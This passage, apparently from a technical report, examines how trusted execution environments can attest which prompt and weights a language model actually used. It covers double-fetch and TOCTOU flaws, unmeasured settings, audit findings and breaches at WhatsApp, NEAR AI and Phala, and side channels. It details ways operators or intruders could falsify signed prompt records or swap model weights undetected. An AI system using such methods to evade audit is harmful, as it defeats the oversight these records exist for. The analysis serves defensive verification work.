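Running in the enclave increased response time by about 34 percent on average. The machine also cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small one without a TEE, mostly because the enclave needs enough memory to hold the whole guardrail system.

The system falls well short of proving what the model read. The wrapper sent its prompts to GPT-5.1 through an external API, so the quote covers the wrapper but not the model. The company that runs the API could have added its own text to the prompts. The developer's standing instructions are part of s, which d doesn't cover. In the Telegram demonstration, d also leaves out the user's prompt, so the quote is tied only to the answer. Adding x and a hash of s to d would be easy, but attesting the model would require cooperation from the company that runs it.

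Duddu and He's system, the Trusted Model Environment, does cover the instructions and the model. It is meant for parties who distrust each other but want a model to work on their combined private data. It produces a chain of signed statements:

- A₁ = Sign(Hash(model weights), nonce)
- A₂ = Sign(Hash(private input), nonce)
- A₃ = Sign(Hash(system prompt, A₂, A₁, output), nonce)

Because A₃ contains both A₁ and A₂, nobody can substitute another model or input without breaking the chain. If the system prompt is secret, its owner publishes a commitment to it, and the verifier compares the commitment with the hash in the attestation.

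Another model checks the output for private information and rewrites it if necessary. Both steps get their own attestations, so an auditor can tell whether the text a user received was the first model's answer or a rewrite. Without them, an auditor might blame the first model for something the rewriting introduced.

The environment hashes the model's weights once at startup, which took about a minute for models with seven to nine billion parameters. Results from PAL*M suggest hashing only once is worthwhile. For a single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, producing the proof raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, and hashing took 27 seconds. In a 50-prompt session with one proof, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. The CPU and GPU attestations took less than a second in both cases.

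PAL*M can also attest how a model was produced, for example by fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset. An auditor can combine that attestation with one about a prompt to trace an answer back to the training data.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a formal model, to verify that an operator who controls the host can't forge or replay their protocol's evidence. The formal model treats the software inside the protected virtual machine as trusted, so the proof covers the messages between the components, but someone still has to read the code that hashes the prompt.

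### What binding leaves open

An operator can make many valid records and show only the one it prefers. Say a model refuses the payroll request from the opening example one time in ten. If the operator sends the request 20 times, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The operator can then give the auditor only the record of a refusal, and every signature and hash in it will be correct.

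Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish nonces that expire, which stops an operator from collecting runs over several weeks. They also suggest accepting only proofs that cover a whole session, including the earlier exchanges. But an operator can still run the request 20 times before the nonce expires, starting a new session each time.

The program could also derive the model's random seed from the nonce, so repeated runs would give the same answer apart from small rounding differences. This works for an evaluator's test questions, but for ordinary traffic the auditor needs a log that includes the other 19 runs.

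The hash also reflects the prompt only as it was when f computed the hash. If f hashes one copy and the model reads another, or if a shared copy changes between the two reads, the quote remains valid for a prompt the model never processed.

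## Changes between the check and the use of a prompt

A program has a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw if its input can change after the program checks or records it but before the program uses it. Premise 5 requires that there be no such flaw between the prompt record and the model.

### A prompt read twice

A protected program gets its requests from outside, usually through a buffer in ordinary memory that the host's software can also write to. Suppose the logger in the "Greet me" chat works directly on that buffer:

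```
1  h   = sha256(shared)      # buffer holds "Greet me"
2  sig = sign(h)
3  ids = tokenize(shared)    # buffer now holds "Insult me"
4  answer = run_model(ids)
```

The host leaves "Greet me" in the buffer until line 1 has finished, then overwrites it with "Insult me". The signed record contains the hash of "Greet me", but the model reads "Insult me". Programmers call this mistake a double fetch because the code fetches the same data from shared memory twice.

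The repair is to copy the request into protected memory once and never look at the shared buffer again:

```
1  n = shared.length         # read once
2  if n > LIMIT: reject
3  private = copy(shared.text, n)
4  h   = sha256(private)
5  sig = sign(h)
6  ids = tokenize(private)
7  answer = run_model(ids)
```

The host can still change the buffer while line 3 is copying it, so the copy may mix parts of both prompts. The record is still accurate, because the program hashes and tokenizes that same copy. The program must also read the length from shared memory only once. If it checked the length there and then read it again for the copy, the host could increase it between the two reads and make the copy overrun the private buffer.

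Encryption helps only if the program decrypts into private memory. With some common ciphers, flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text, and a separate checksum is needed to detect the change. If a program verifies the checksum on the shared buffer and then reads the buffer again to decrypt it, an attacker can alter the prompt between the two reads.

### How the host finds the right moment

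On an ordinary computer, the gap between lines 1 and 3 of the faulty logger might last a few microseconds, so an attacker would need luck to act within it. A TEE's host can time the attack deliberately because it decides when the protected program runs.

In *AsyncShock*, Weichbrodt, Kurmus and colleagues (2016) built a tool that exploits the gap between check and use on SGX. They first tried pausing threads with timed signals from Linux, but changing the delay did not change the success rate. Their second method uses the page tables, which the operating system controls. The tool removes the permission to read or execute a chosen page of the enclave. When the enclave next touches that page, the processor reports a fault to the operating system, which tells the attacker how far the program has got. The tool can then hold that thread, let another one run, and restore the permission later.

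To attack the faulty logger, an operator would remove the permission from the page that contains the tokenizer. The enclave would hash "Greet me", then stop when it called the tokenizer. The operator could take an hour to replace the text before letting the enclave continue.

On two types of Intel Skylake processor, the tool reliably exploited TOCTOU flaws and a related kind of bug in which a program uses memory it has already released. In one example, Weichbrodt and colleagues took control of which instruction the enclave executed next. They also found that Intel's development kit automatically copied simple inputs into the enclave, but not data that the inputs pointed to. A chat request is often stored as a list of messages with a pointer to the text of each. A developer who relied on the automatic copy would have protected the list but not the text of the messages, which would have stayed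 outside the enclave.

### Flaws in the software around enclaves

Most developers use a runtime, a library that is supposed to move data in and out of an enclave safely. In *A Tale of Two Worlds* (2019), Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues read the source code of eight open-source runtimes, including those of Intel, Microsoft and Google. They found flaws in all eight, 35 in total, and sorted them into ten classes. Many of the flaws let the host trick an enclave into reading or overwriting its own secrets.

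Only one runtime, Graphene-SGX, had exploitable double fetches. In one of them, the enclave called the host to accept a network connection and received a pointer to the caller's address. The code checked that the pointer pointed outside the enclave, then read it again from shared memory to copy the data. Between the two reads, the host could replace it with a pointer to the enclave's memory. Graphene-SGX later became Gramine, which researchers used to run Llama2 7B inside SGX, so this code is close to what a protected model server might use.

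Microsoft's runtime had a similar mistake in its attestation function. The function fetched the size of a quote from the host twice, reserved memory based on the first value, and passed the second value to the application. A host that returned a larger value the second time could make Microsoft's sample program leak up to 10 kilobytes of protected memory.

The developers confirmed the flaws, and the projects adopted the missing checks. The work led to five entries in the public CVE vulnerability list and to patches for the Intel, Microsoft and Google runtimes, among others. Intel changed how its runtime measured the length of text after Van Bulck and colleagues showed that the old method leaked information. When Microsoft tried to adopt the same change, it forgot the zero byte that marks the end of the text, which turned a leak into possible memory corruption. In a later talk, *Ramming Enclave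 Gates*, Van Bulck and Alder counted more than 40 flaws in 11 classes. An auditor should find out which version of the runtime the measurement covers and whether that version predates these fixes.

### Between the template and the tokenizer

Safely copying the request protects the prompt only at the first step. The prompt can still change when the software applies the chat template, tokenizes the result, passes it to the model server or sends it to the GPU.

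If the template and the tokenizer both run in protected memory, the operator's software can't change the string as it passes from one to the other. Other code inside the TEE can, such as a plug-in that shortens long conversations, and so can an intruder who has broken into the server.

Honest mistakes seem more likely here than attacks. A developer who adds logging to an existing server might apply the template a second time to get a copy for the log. If the template inserts the date and the request arrives just before midnight, the model and the log can get different dates. Some tokenizers also add a marker at the start of the text, which a hash of the string would not cover. Hashing the tokenizer's output token IDs instead would include the marker.

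### Between the logger and the model server

Putting a small logger in front of a server such as vLLM is easier than changing the server. The prompt then has to travel from the logger to the server, and who can change it on the way depends on where the two programs run.

If the logger and the model server run in the same confidential virtual machine and exchange data through private memory, the host can't access the message, but any program with administrator rights inside the machine could alter it. If they run in two confidential virtual machines, the message crosses a network that the host controls. The logger should then check the server's attestation quote, encrypt the connection, and number each message so that the host can't resend an old one. If the model server has no TEE, nothing the logger does can prevent the message from being changed before the model processes it.

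Even if the connection is perfect, the server may change the prompt after receiving it, by applying its own template or trimming the conversation. The server should therefore hash the token list it is about to process and return the signed hash with its answer. A logger that sends token IDs instead of text can hash them too, and sign only if the two hashes match. In this design, the server produces the essential part of the record, and the logger serves mainly as a cross-check.

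### Between the CPU and the GPU

Gu and colleagues point out that without confidential mode, an administrator on the host can freely change a GPU's memory and control registers. Even if a virtual machine hashed the token list in private memory and sent the list correctly to the GPU, the operator could still overwrite it there before the model read it.

Confidential mode on an H100 closes most of this gap by blocking the host from the protected memory and encrypting the link. To see what the host could still reach, Gu and colleagues read the entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time. With the mode on, the share of fields that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94 percent to 0.02 percent. NVIDIA has not published what each of the remaining 1,042 fields does. Gu and colleagues also found an unprotected command queue that an attacker might use to direct the GPU to a different set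 of commands, although the GPU's signature check on commands may stop this.

A programming error can have the same effect as an attack, with or without confidential mode. To save time, a server may copy token IDs to the GPU in the background and reuse the same buffer for each batch. If it refills the buffer before the copy has finished, the GPU gets tokens from the wrong request. The software has to wait for a signal that the copy is complete, or use a new buffer each time.

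### When the server reuses cached states

Cached states can stay in storage for hours before a request uses them, which gives an attacker far more time than any of the other gaps. They also take up a lot of memory. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, the key-value states take up 128 kilobytes per token, so a 2,000-token system prompt produces about 260 megabytes of states from 8 kilobytes of token IDs. Operators therefore have a reason to move the states out of scarce GPU memory to ordinary memory, disk or another machine, where their own software may be able to change them.

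An operator could store the cached states of a different system prompt under the expected name. A weak lookup method could cause the same mix-up by accident, for example if it identified each cached prompt by a short hash and two prompts shared the same hash.

To prevent this, the TEE can encrypt the states before they leave protected memory and attach a checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The checksum should cover the states, the hash of the model, and every token ID up to that point. When the states return, the program copies them into protected memory before verifying the checksum, for the same reason it copies the prompt. For a short test, turning off caching is simpler.

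### Code that changes after the measurement

Attestation has its own time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, because the launch measurement may be weeks old by the time the model processes a prompt. A new quote doesn't help much, since it repeats the same measurement.

De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, studied the problem on microcontrollers, the tiny processors in devices such as electricity meters. These devices hash their current program memory whenever a verifier asks. Malware can falsify a meter's readings all month and restore the original program just before the next check. The paper defines security against this as a game:

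1. The verifier picks a starting time, t₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software.
3. At a later time, t₁, the verifier sends a random challenge.
4. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the answer as proof that the memory holds the expected program M, even though the memory differed from M at some moment between t₀ and t₁.

A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

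Checking often enough to catch malware that erases itself would take too much of the processor's time. Suppose the fastest such malware needs one million processor cycles to break in, do its work and erase itself. The device must then leave no more than a million cycles between checks. Hashing 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles, so less than 22 percent of the processor's time would remain for its normal work.

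The proposed solution, RATA, adds a small circuit that detects every write to program memory. In one version, the circuit stores the time of the latest write where software can read it but not change it, and the device's answer covers that value. If the verifier last approved an update on March 1 and the stored time is March 9, someone has changed the program since, even if they changed it back. The other version needs no clock. After a change, it stores the challenge from the next genuine request, so the verifier can tell which two checks the change happened between.

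De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved both designs secure under the definition and used automated tools to verify the circuits. The additions increased the processor's logic and registers by less than 5 percent. They also made most checks faster, because a device whose program hasn't changed needs to attest only the 32-byte stored value.

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP quotes contain no such timestamp. RATA monitors only program memory, so it wouldn't detect a changed prompt or an attacker who misuses existing code without modifying it. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) shows the same problem in DICE, a standard in which a device derives its identity keys from the software it runs at startup.

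### Attesting the path a program takes

An attacker can often take over a program without changing its code. A typical attack sends an input too long for its buffer, and the excess overwrites the address where the program will continue. The program then runs its own instructions in an order the developer did not intend.

Control-flow attestation records that order. *C-FLAT* (2016), an early system built on TrustZone, adds instructions to a program so that it reports each step to a trusted service, which combines the steps into a single fingerprint. For a logger in which code block A receives the prompt, B hashes it, C tokenizes it and D runs the model, the service would compute H(H(H(H(0, A), B), C), D), where H is a hash function. If an intruder made the program jump from A straight to C, the fingerprint would lack B and no longer match the expected one.

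A verifier can tell from a single fingerprint that something went wrong, but not where. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), some later designs send a log of the individual jumps instead, and some of these pause the program until the verifier confirms receipt. These methods all detect an attack after it happens. *HPCCFA* (2026) contrasts them with control-flow integrity, in which the processor or software blocks certain illegal jumps as they happen.

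The path isn't enough to identify a prompt, because a model's layers carry out largely the same steps for any two prompts with the same number of tokens. Swapping one for the other may hardly change the path. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) notes that the proof can also include the program's data inputs, which would tie the result to a particular prompt. Much of this research concerns small embedded devices, but *WarpGuard* (2026) is a step towards attesting programs that run on a CPU and a GPU together, as a model server does.

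### Attesting everything that enters

In *EXIA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Huang, Kao and colleagues observe that attacks of this kind begin with an unexpected write to the program's memory. The verifier therefore does not need to follow the program's every step if it can confirm that the program started correctly and received only the expected inputs, in the expected order. They call this method External-Input Attestation.

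Their main prototype runs on SEV-SNP, which lets a virtual machine divide its software into four privilege levels. The part that measures inputs runs at the highest level, the protected application lower down, and the guest operating system at the bottom. Each input goes through these steps:

1. The host program hands the input to the measuring software.
2. The measuring software copies it into a buffer that neither the host nor the guest operating system can access.
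3. It hashes the buffer and adds the result to a running chain, Eᵢ = H(Eᵢ₋₁, H(inputᵢ)).
4. It sets a flag to show that the input is new.
5. The application checks the flag, reads the input, and clears both. If the flag isn't set, it stops.

Step 2 applies the copy-once repair used for the faulty logger. The flag prevents the host from making the application process an old input again. At the end, the user recomputes the chain from the inputs they sent and compares the final values. An attacker who takes over the application with a malicious input can't erase the record of that input, because the measuring software added it to the chain before the application processed it, and the application can't alter the chain.

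A second prototype, on the experimental Penglai TEE, avoids the copy. It takes away the host's access to the page that holds the input, measures the page, and only then lets the application read it.

Hashing accounts for most of the overhead. On SEV-SNP it took 1.51 milliseconds per 4-kilobyte page, which holds 1,024 token IDs, so a 100,000-token prompt would take about 150 milliseconds. That rate, 2.7 megabytes per second, is far below what a server processor can manage with optimized code. Huang and colleagues suggest hardware acceleration and hashing in parallel with the main program. They also mention hashing a random sample of the inputs, but this would be a poor choice for a prompt record because a single changed word could fall outside the sample.

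The overhead for running a small image-recognition model, LeNet-5, fell from 18.3 percent to about 1.2 percent as the batches grew. For the larger AlexNet, it never exceeded 2.6 percent. The only language model tested was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and training it on Penglai added an overhead of 0.47 percent. None of the tests used a GPU or a model of the size that companies now offer.

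The more serious limit is that the verifier has to know every input. An evaluator who has a server to themselves knows every input, but on a shared server the chain also includes other customers' prompts. The operator could reveal only the hashes of those prompts, which would be enough to recompute the chain. However, the evaluator couldn't tell from the hashes whether one of the prompts contained an attack that took over the server.

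The chain also covers the request only as it entered the application, before the template and the tokenizer, so it needs to be combined with a hash of the token IDs. The chain makes it harder to take over the server unnoticed, and the token hash records what an intact server gave the model.

### Recording from the model's own buffer

Each gap exists because the software records one copy of the prompt and uses another. The safest design therefore makes the record from the same buffer the model reads, as late as possible. Hashing a 100,000-token list at one gigabyte per second takes only 0.4 milliseconds. Adding this step to a modern serving program is harder, because the buffer that reaches the GPU rarely contains one complete prompt.

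A server usually mixes tokens from many users in one batch and may split a long prompt across several batches. The 100,000-token prompt would arrive in 13 parts if each held up to 8,192 tokens. The logger has to keep a separate running hash for each request and add the parts in order. If the server runs short of memory, it may discard a request's states and process its tokens again later, and the logger has to check that the second list of tokens matches the first.

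With prefix caching, the buffer lacks the tokens whose states the server already has, such as those of a shared system prompt. When the server computes those states, it can store a hash of the tokens with them, and later start the new request's running hash from there. This adds almost no extra work, provided that the states themselves are protected.

Some servers have a small model guess several tokens ahead and a large model check the guesses. The large model therefore processes some tokens that it then rejects. A record of the raw buffer would include the rejected tokens, so the logger has to mark which tokens became part of the answer.

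If an image becomes 500 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, at two bytes per number, the logger has to hash about 4 megabytes instead of 2 kilobytes of placeholders. The encoder often produces these embeddings on the GPU, so the server must either hash them there or copy them back to the CPU's memory.

Reading the token IDs back from the GPU would come closest to recording what the model received. The amount of data is tiny, but the standard software slowed so much in the B200 benchmark because it had to wait for copies from the GPU. A server could avoid much of that delay by copying the IDs in the background and signing the record once the answer is complete. Hashing the IDs in protected CPU memory just before they go to the GPU is simpler, but the verifier must then rely on the encrypted link and NVIDIA's driver for the last step.

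Recording the prompt this late makes the logger part of the serving program, so reviewers have to inspect much more code than they would for a small relay. They can concentrate on the path from the final token list to the GPU, but they also have to make sure that nothing else in the program can write to the buffer that holds the list.

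## Incomplete measurements and flaws in the attested code

Even if a prompt reaches the model unchanged, the accuracy of the record depends on the code that makes it. Premise 6 requires that this code record what it should and that the measurement cover everything that could change the code's behavior. Either requirement can fail while the hardware works perfectly. The quote would still be valid if an operator started the approved logger with an unmeasured setting that makes it skip certain customers, or if an intruder exploited a bug in the logger to rewrite prompts.

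### Settings outside the measurement

A launch measurement covers the software a machine starts with, but model servers also depend on files and settings that arrive later. Some of these, such as network addresses and certificates, differ between machines, so including them would give a thousand otherwise identical servers a thousand different measurements. Developers therefore leave such files out of the measurement, but the unmeasured files can also contain more dangerous settings.

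Gloria Z uses the term "measurement completeness" for the goal that the measurement cover every component that influences the model's answers, and considers gaps in it perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. The table shows how common kinds of gap could falsify a prompt record:

| Outside the measurement | What an operator could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Load a library that changes prompts after the logger hashes them | Accept only listed variables and values |
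| Feature flag | Add a hidden system prompt for some users | Put flags in a measured configuration file |
| Launch argument | Select a different chat template | Measure the full command line |
| Weights loaded later | Run a different model | Hash the weights and include the hash in the record |
| Debug mode | Read and change protected memory | Reject quotes whose attributes allow debugging |

Tinfoil, one of the companies whose designs Gloria Z describes, extends its measurement in two steps. The measured command line commits to a configuration file. A small program runs before anything else, enforces that file, collects the GPU's attestation and adds the results to the signed report.

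A poorly designed hash of a model's weights can miss important changes. If a program joins all the numbers in the model's matrices and hashes the result, a matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) has the same hash as one with the rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), although the two compute different things. The hash should therefore include each matrix's name and shape. If the program hashes 16-bit weights and the server then compresses them to four bits, someone could also alter the model during compression, and the hash would not detect it.

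In November 2026, an intruder replaced the weights of a DeepSeek model hosted by the company Prime Intellect with a version modified to refuse almost nothing. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reports that the chat template, tokenizer, serving configuration and scores on two capability tests stayed the same. If the server had run in a TEE, a measurement of its software alone would also have stayed the same, but a hash of the weights would have exposed the swap.

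### Three findings from the WhatsApp audit

Meta built a service that summarizes WhatsApp users' messages with a language model running in confidential virtual machines, and hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine it before launch. Six consultants did the main review in February 2025, with full access to the source code. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unresolved and explained why for each.

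One of the severe findings concerned environment variables, named settings that a program reads when it starts. The host supplied them in files that the protected machine loaded after it was measured. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD names a library to load before all others, and that library's functions replace ordinary functions of the same name. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a malicious library, disguised as a configuration file, replaces a service with a backdoored copy. Against a prompt logger, an attacker could replace the hash function with one that returns the hash of "Greet me" whatever the model reads.

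Meta now restricts which characters the environment variables can contain and rejects dangerous names such as LD_PRELOAD. The auditors had recommended extracting only the values the software needs. Their approach seems safer, because a list of forbidden names blocks only the variables someone thought to include.

Another severe finding involved ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it has. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. Hess and colleagues wrote a table, 176 bytes when compiled, for a nonexistent device. When the protected machine started, its operating system ran the table's program and wrote a test value to a memory address the auditors had chosen. The measurement didn't change, because the tables aren't part of the machine's initial memory. An operator could try the same method to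 overwrite a logger's instructions. Meta responded with a custom bootloader that verifies the tables' signatures, and according to Trail of Bits, tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

A finding that the auditors rated as low severity matters more for prompt records. Meta publishes a hash of each folder of system prompts or model weights. To compute it, the software hashes each file's contents, puts the hashes in order of file name, and hashes the list. The names themselves don't enter the hash, so these two folders from the audit report match:

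| Folder | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | `summarize_long_conversations.json`: "LONG PROMPT" | `summarize_short_conversations.json`: "SHORT PROMPT" |
| Altered | `ignored.json`: "LONG PROMPT" | `summarize_long_conversations.json`: "SHORT PROMPT" |

With the altered folder, the service would use the short-conversation prompt for long conversations. An insider could also hide a malicious prompt in a file that reviewers think the service never uses, then rename the files so that the service reads it. Hashing the folder as a single archive, with the file names included, would prevent this.

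Meta replied that these folders can't introduce unmeasured code, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. But swapping a prompt changes what the model reads without adding any code. The audit report's summary lists the problem as resolved, while its detailed finding marks it unresolved.

### The breach at NEAR AI

NEAR AI sells access to models that run in TEEs. In early November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models, and was able to execute code on one inference server. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests on that server on November 8, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE.

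The company explains that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) confirms that SGLang runs inside the TEE. It also notes that NEAR AI hasn't identified the affected versions or said whether it contacted everyone whose requests passed through the server that day.

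According to Miller, SGLang has an administrative route for updating a model's weights, and data sent to that route can run as code. The route is supposed to require a password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an outside request reach the administrative routes. The company's report mentions only the flaw in SGLang.

A more complete measurement wouldn't have helped here. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that checks providers' attestations daily, found in May that quotes for several NEAR AI models already committed to a hash of the configuration. A verifier could therefore confirm which configuration a server used, including that it had no password.

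Neither NEAR AI nor Miller reports any altered prompts, but an intruder with the same access could probably falsify a prompt record made by the model server. They could let the server hash "Greet me" and then overwrite the token list before the model reads it. If the server held a signing key, they could also use it to sign prompts that the model never received. The quote would still be valid. An auditor would have to discount every record the server signed while the intruder could have had access. They might have to discount older records too, because an earlier attack through the same opening could have gone undetected.

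### The breach at Phala

Researchers at the security company Dragos discovered several prompt thefts by planting unique links and passwords in about two million prompts between July and November 2026. Any later use of a planted link or password showed that somebody had read the prompt, as The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) explains. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, then dropped three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) doesn't name the three, but includes Phala's incident report in its list of security announcements from providers.

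Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of the three. Drawing on Phala's account, Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode and that the attack also required breaching Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported cases of Phala's production traffic passing through software left in this mode.

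*Is private inference real yet?* had reported a related weakness in May. Phala's models on the service RedPill started from development images that allowed remote login. A script in each image installed whatever login key the operator supplied. The measurement covered the script but not the choice of key. The production version of the same software doesn't allow remote login. It is unclear whether the server breached in November used one of the development images.

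With such a login, an operator could change prompts after the logger hashed them, and the quote would still be valid because the measured image was designed to allow the login. A verifier therefore has to check what the image permits, as well as whether its measurement is on the provider's list. If a bypass mode skips the TEE, the server can't produce a valid quote of its own, but a verifier's software might still accept a record with no quote or with a quote from another machine.

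Phala had also suffered an attack in June that began outside the TEE. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), someone used a flaw in its cloud management interface to install a malicious startup script on customers' confidential virtual machines. The script may have read the machines' decrypted environment variables. If a customer had stored a record-signing key in those variables, the attacker could have used it to sign false records on any computer.

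These incidents exposed prompts, and the evidence so far doesn't show that anyone changed them. But Dragos also found that one seller on a marketplace for model access adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

### Small images and reproducible builds

A smaller machine image gives an intruder fewer openings. Gloria Z describes an image that would contain only the operating system's kernel, a startup program and the application, with no remote login, command shell or tool for installing software. Developers don't always remove this much. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, a 2025 review of the software that NEAR AI's and Phala's services run on, found that production images still included the QEMU guest agent, a program that accepts commands from the host.

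The flaw at NEAR AI was in the model server, SGLang, so trimming the operating system would not have removed it. The company could have built SGLang without the weight-update route, or at least protected that route with a password. But large parts of a model server cannot be removed, and neither can the GPU driver, which needs a full kernel.

The auditor also has to know that the image came from the source code they read. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a byte-identical file. The auditor can therefore build the image, calculate its expected measurement and compare it with the one in the quote. Even a timestamp written into a file during the build would change the measurement, so developers have to remove such differences and fix the exact version of every component.

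Outsiders couldn't rebuild the WhatsApp images. Meta compiled the startup firmware by hand and kept it in internal storage. Hess and colleagues describe how one engineer could exploit this. The firmware should compare full 32-byte hashes of the files it loads, but the engineer installs a version that compares only the first four bytes. This version behaves normally in tests. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so someone who can test a million altered startup files per second would need about 72 minutes on average to find a match. The machine would then run the malicious file under an approved measurement.

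Meta responded by automating its builds and verifying the source of each file. It is still working towards reproducible builds. Other developers use an outside build service, such as GitHub Actions, that signs a statement linking a file to its source, so the verifier must trust that service.

An auditor can't determine from a reproducible build whether the source is correct. NEAR AI says its code, dependencies and configuration were public, yet the flaws remained.

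### Public logs of released binaries

Meta must register the code it approves for the service in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a second audit of the WhatsApp service, explains that Cloudflare maintains this log, which includes images and hashes of the model's prompts. To run a special version against one user, Meta would have to leave a public trace. An auditor can also look up a measurement from an old prompt record to find which release it belonged to.

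A log entry doesn't mean anyone has inspected the release. Hess and colleagues call the security standard "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run for a while if somebody is likely to discover it later. They recommend a fixed maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it for inspection. They also found that entries never expired, which could have let an operator keep running an old release with known flaws. Meta has fixed this. An auditor still needs a copy of every image, because a hash is little use for finding a bug after the provider has deleted the file.

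### What outside reviewers miss

Most of this software has had little professional scrutiny. In November, Miller knew of only one professional audit, by zkSecurity, of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted mode. The audit left out dcap-qvl, the quote-checking library whose critical flaw became public in January 2026, and recommended auditing it separately.

Much of the remaining work falls to volunteers and small companies. One of them, teemoon, makes an Android app for NEAR AI and has reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control routes had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy separated those routes from outside requests. But they missed both steps of the attack, as teemoon later acknowledged. One of the routes could run code, and the proxy had a flaw. Four volunteer reviews also overlooked the flaw in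 Venice's encryption.

Finding the weak configuration was harder in some ways, because it meant reading dozens of releases. The reviewers might have caught the rest by sending forbidden requests to a test server. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of negative testing, in which developers deliberately supply malicious inputs and make components misbehave, and believes it could have caught many of the WhatsApp issues.

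Paid audits have limits too. The WhatsApp auditors did not review the firmware and drivers from AMD and NVIDIA or fully analyze the open-source model software. One of the repairs they reported added the client's connection nonce to each quote, but this left the service open to the relay attacks described earlier. Trail of Bits itself recommends linking the quote more strongly to the connection. A prompt record should therefore identify the exact release, so auditors can reassess it when someone finds a flaw.

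### Can the serving code stay secret?

A provider can keep its weights secret more easily than its code. Gloria Z suggests that weights and prompts may just be inputs to arithmetic, in which case a verifier could read the program without seeing them. But the WhatsApp audit found that Meta's servers loaded weights from "pickle" files, which can contain code that runs when a program opens them. Meta fixed the problem. Formats such as safetensors avoid it by storing weights without executable code.

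A provider could publish the part of its serving code that applies the template, tokenizes the text, hashes the token IDs and signs the record. This part would pass the token IDs to a secret engine with no network access. The verifier would then know exactly which tokens entered the engine. But the engine could contain a hidden instruction and add it in front of those tokens before they reach the model's first layer. To rule this out, the provider would also have to publish all the code up to and including that layer's input, along with the code that manages cached states.

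Publishing the compiled program without its source code, as Meta planned to do for its images, lets outsiders search for suspicious behavior. This is a weak substitute for publishing the source, because changing a single instruction could be enough to create a backdoor, as Hess and colleagues warn.

The provider can instead show the source to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer builds the program, signs its measurement and publishes a verdict. Meta already gives selected security partners this kind of access to its model weights. A regulator may accept such a verdict, but a user has to trust the reviewer. An AI auditor inside a TEE could also read the source and release only its conclusions. But one of the coding agents that Xie and colleagues tested missed planted violations even in their small relay, so a clean verdict on a full model server would be weak evidence.

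Two rival states are unlikely to trust the same reviewer, but each could send its own to a shared site to read the code, build it and take home only the measurement. Both would have to trust the computer and compiler used for the build, and they would have to repeat the process for every update.

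## Side channels, induced faults and physical attacks

Correct code still depends on the chip that runs it. Premise 7 requires the hardware to withstand physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through timing, memory access patterns or power use. Researchers have broken this premise many times. How much that damages a prompt record depends on what the attacker gains:

- If the operator can only read the prompt, the user loses privacy but the record stays true.
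- If the operator steals an attestation key, they can sign a quote for any prompt and any measurement on an ordinary laptop.
- If the operator changes protected memory or causes errors in the program's calculations, a genuine quote can accompany a false record.

Some attacks do more than one of these things, depending on their target. For example, a technique that reveals a prompt may also reveal the key a model server uses to sign its records.

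### Reading prompts from outside

The host can block access to memory pages and wait for faults to find out which 4-kilobyte page a protected program is using, as in the AsyncShock attack. The host can get finer detail from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that stores recently used data in 64-byte lines, because it shares parts of the cache with the protected machine. On Intel TDX, the host's access to an address takes measurably longer if the protected machine has just used the matching line. The host can therefore work out which line the program used without decrypting anything.

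*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combined both methods to recover prompts from TDX machines. The attack targeted the tokenizer, which looks up pieces of text in tables, so the addresses it visits depend on the text. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the leak with the text "_BPE", where the underscore stands for a space. The tokenizer looks up the four characters and checks which neighbors it can merge: "_" with "B", "B" with "P", or "P" with "E". If it treats "_B" as one piece in the next round, the host knows which merge it made. By following every round, the host recovers the tokens.

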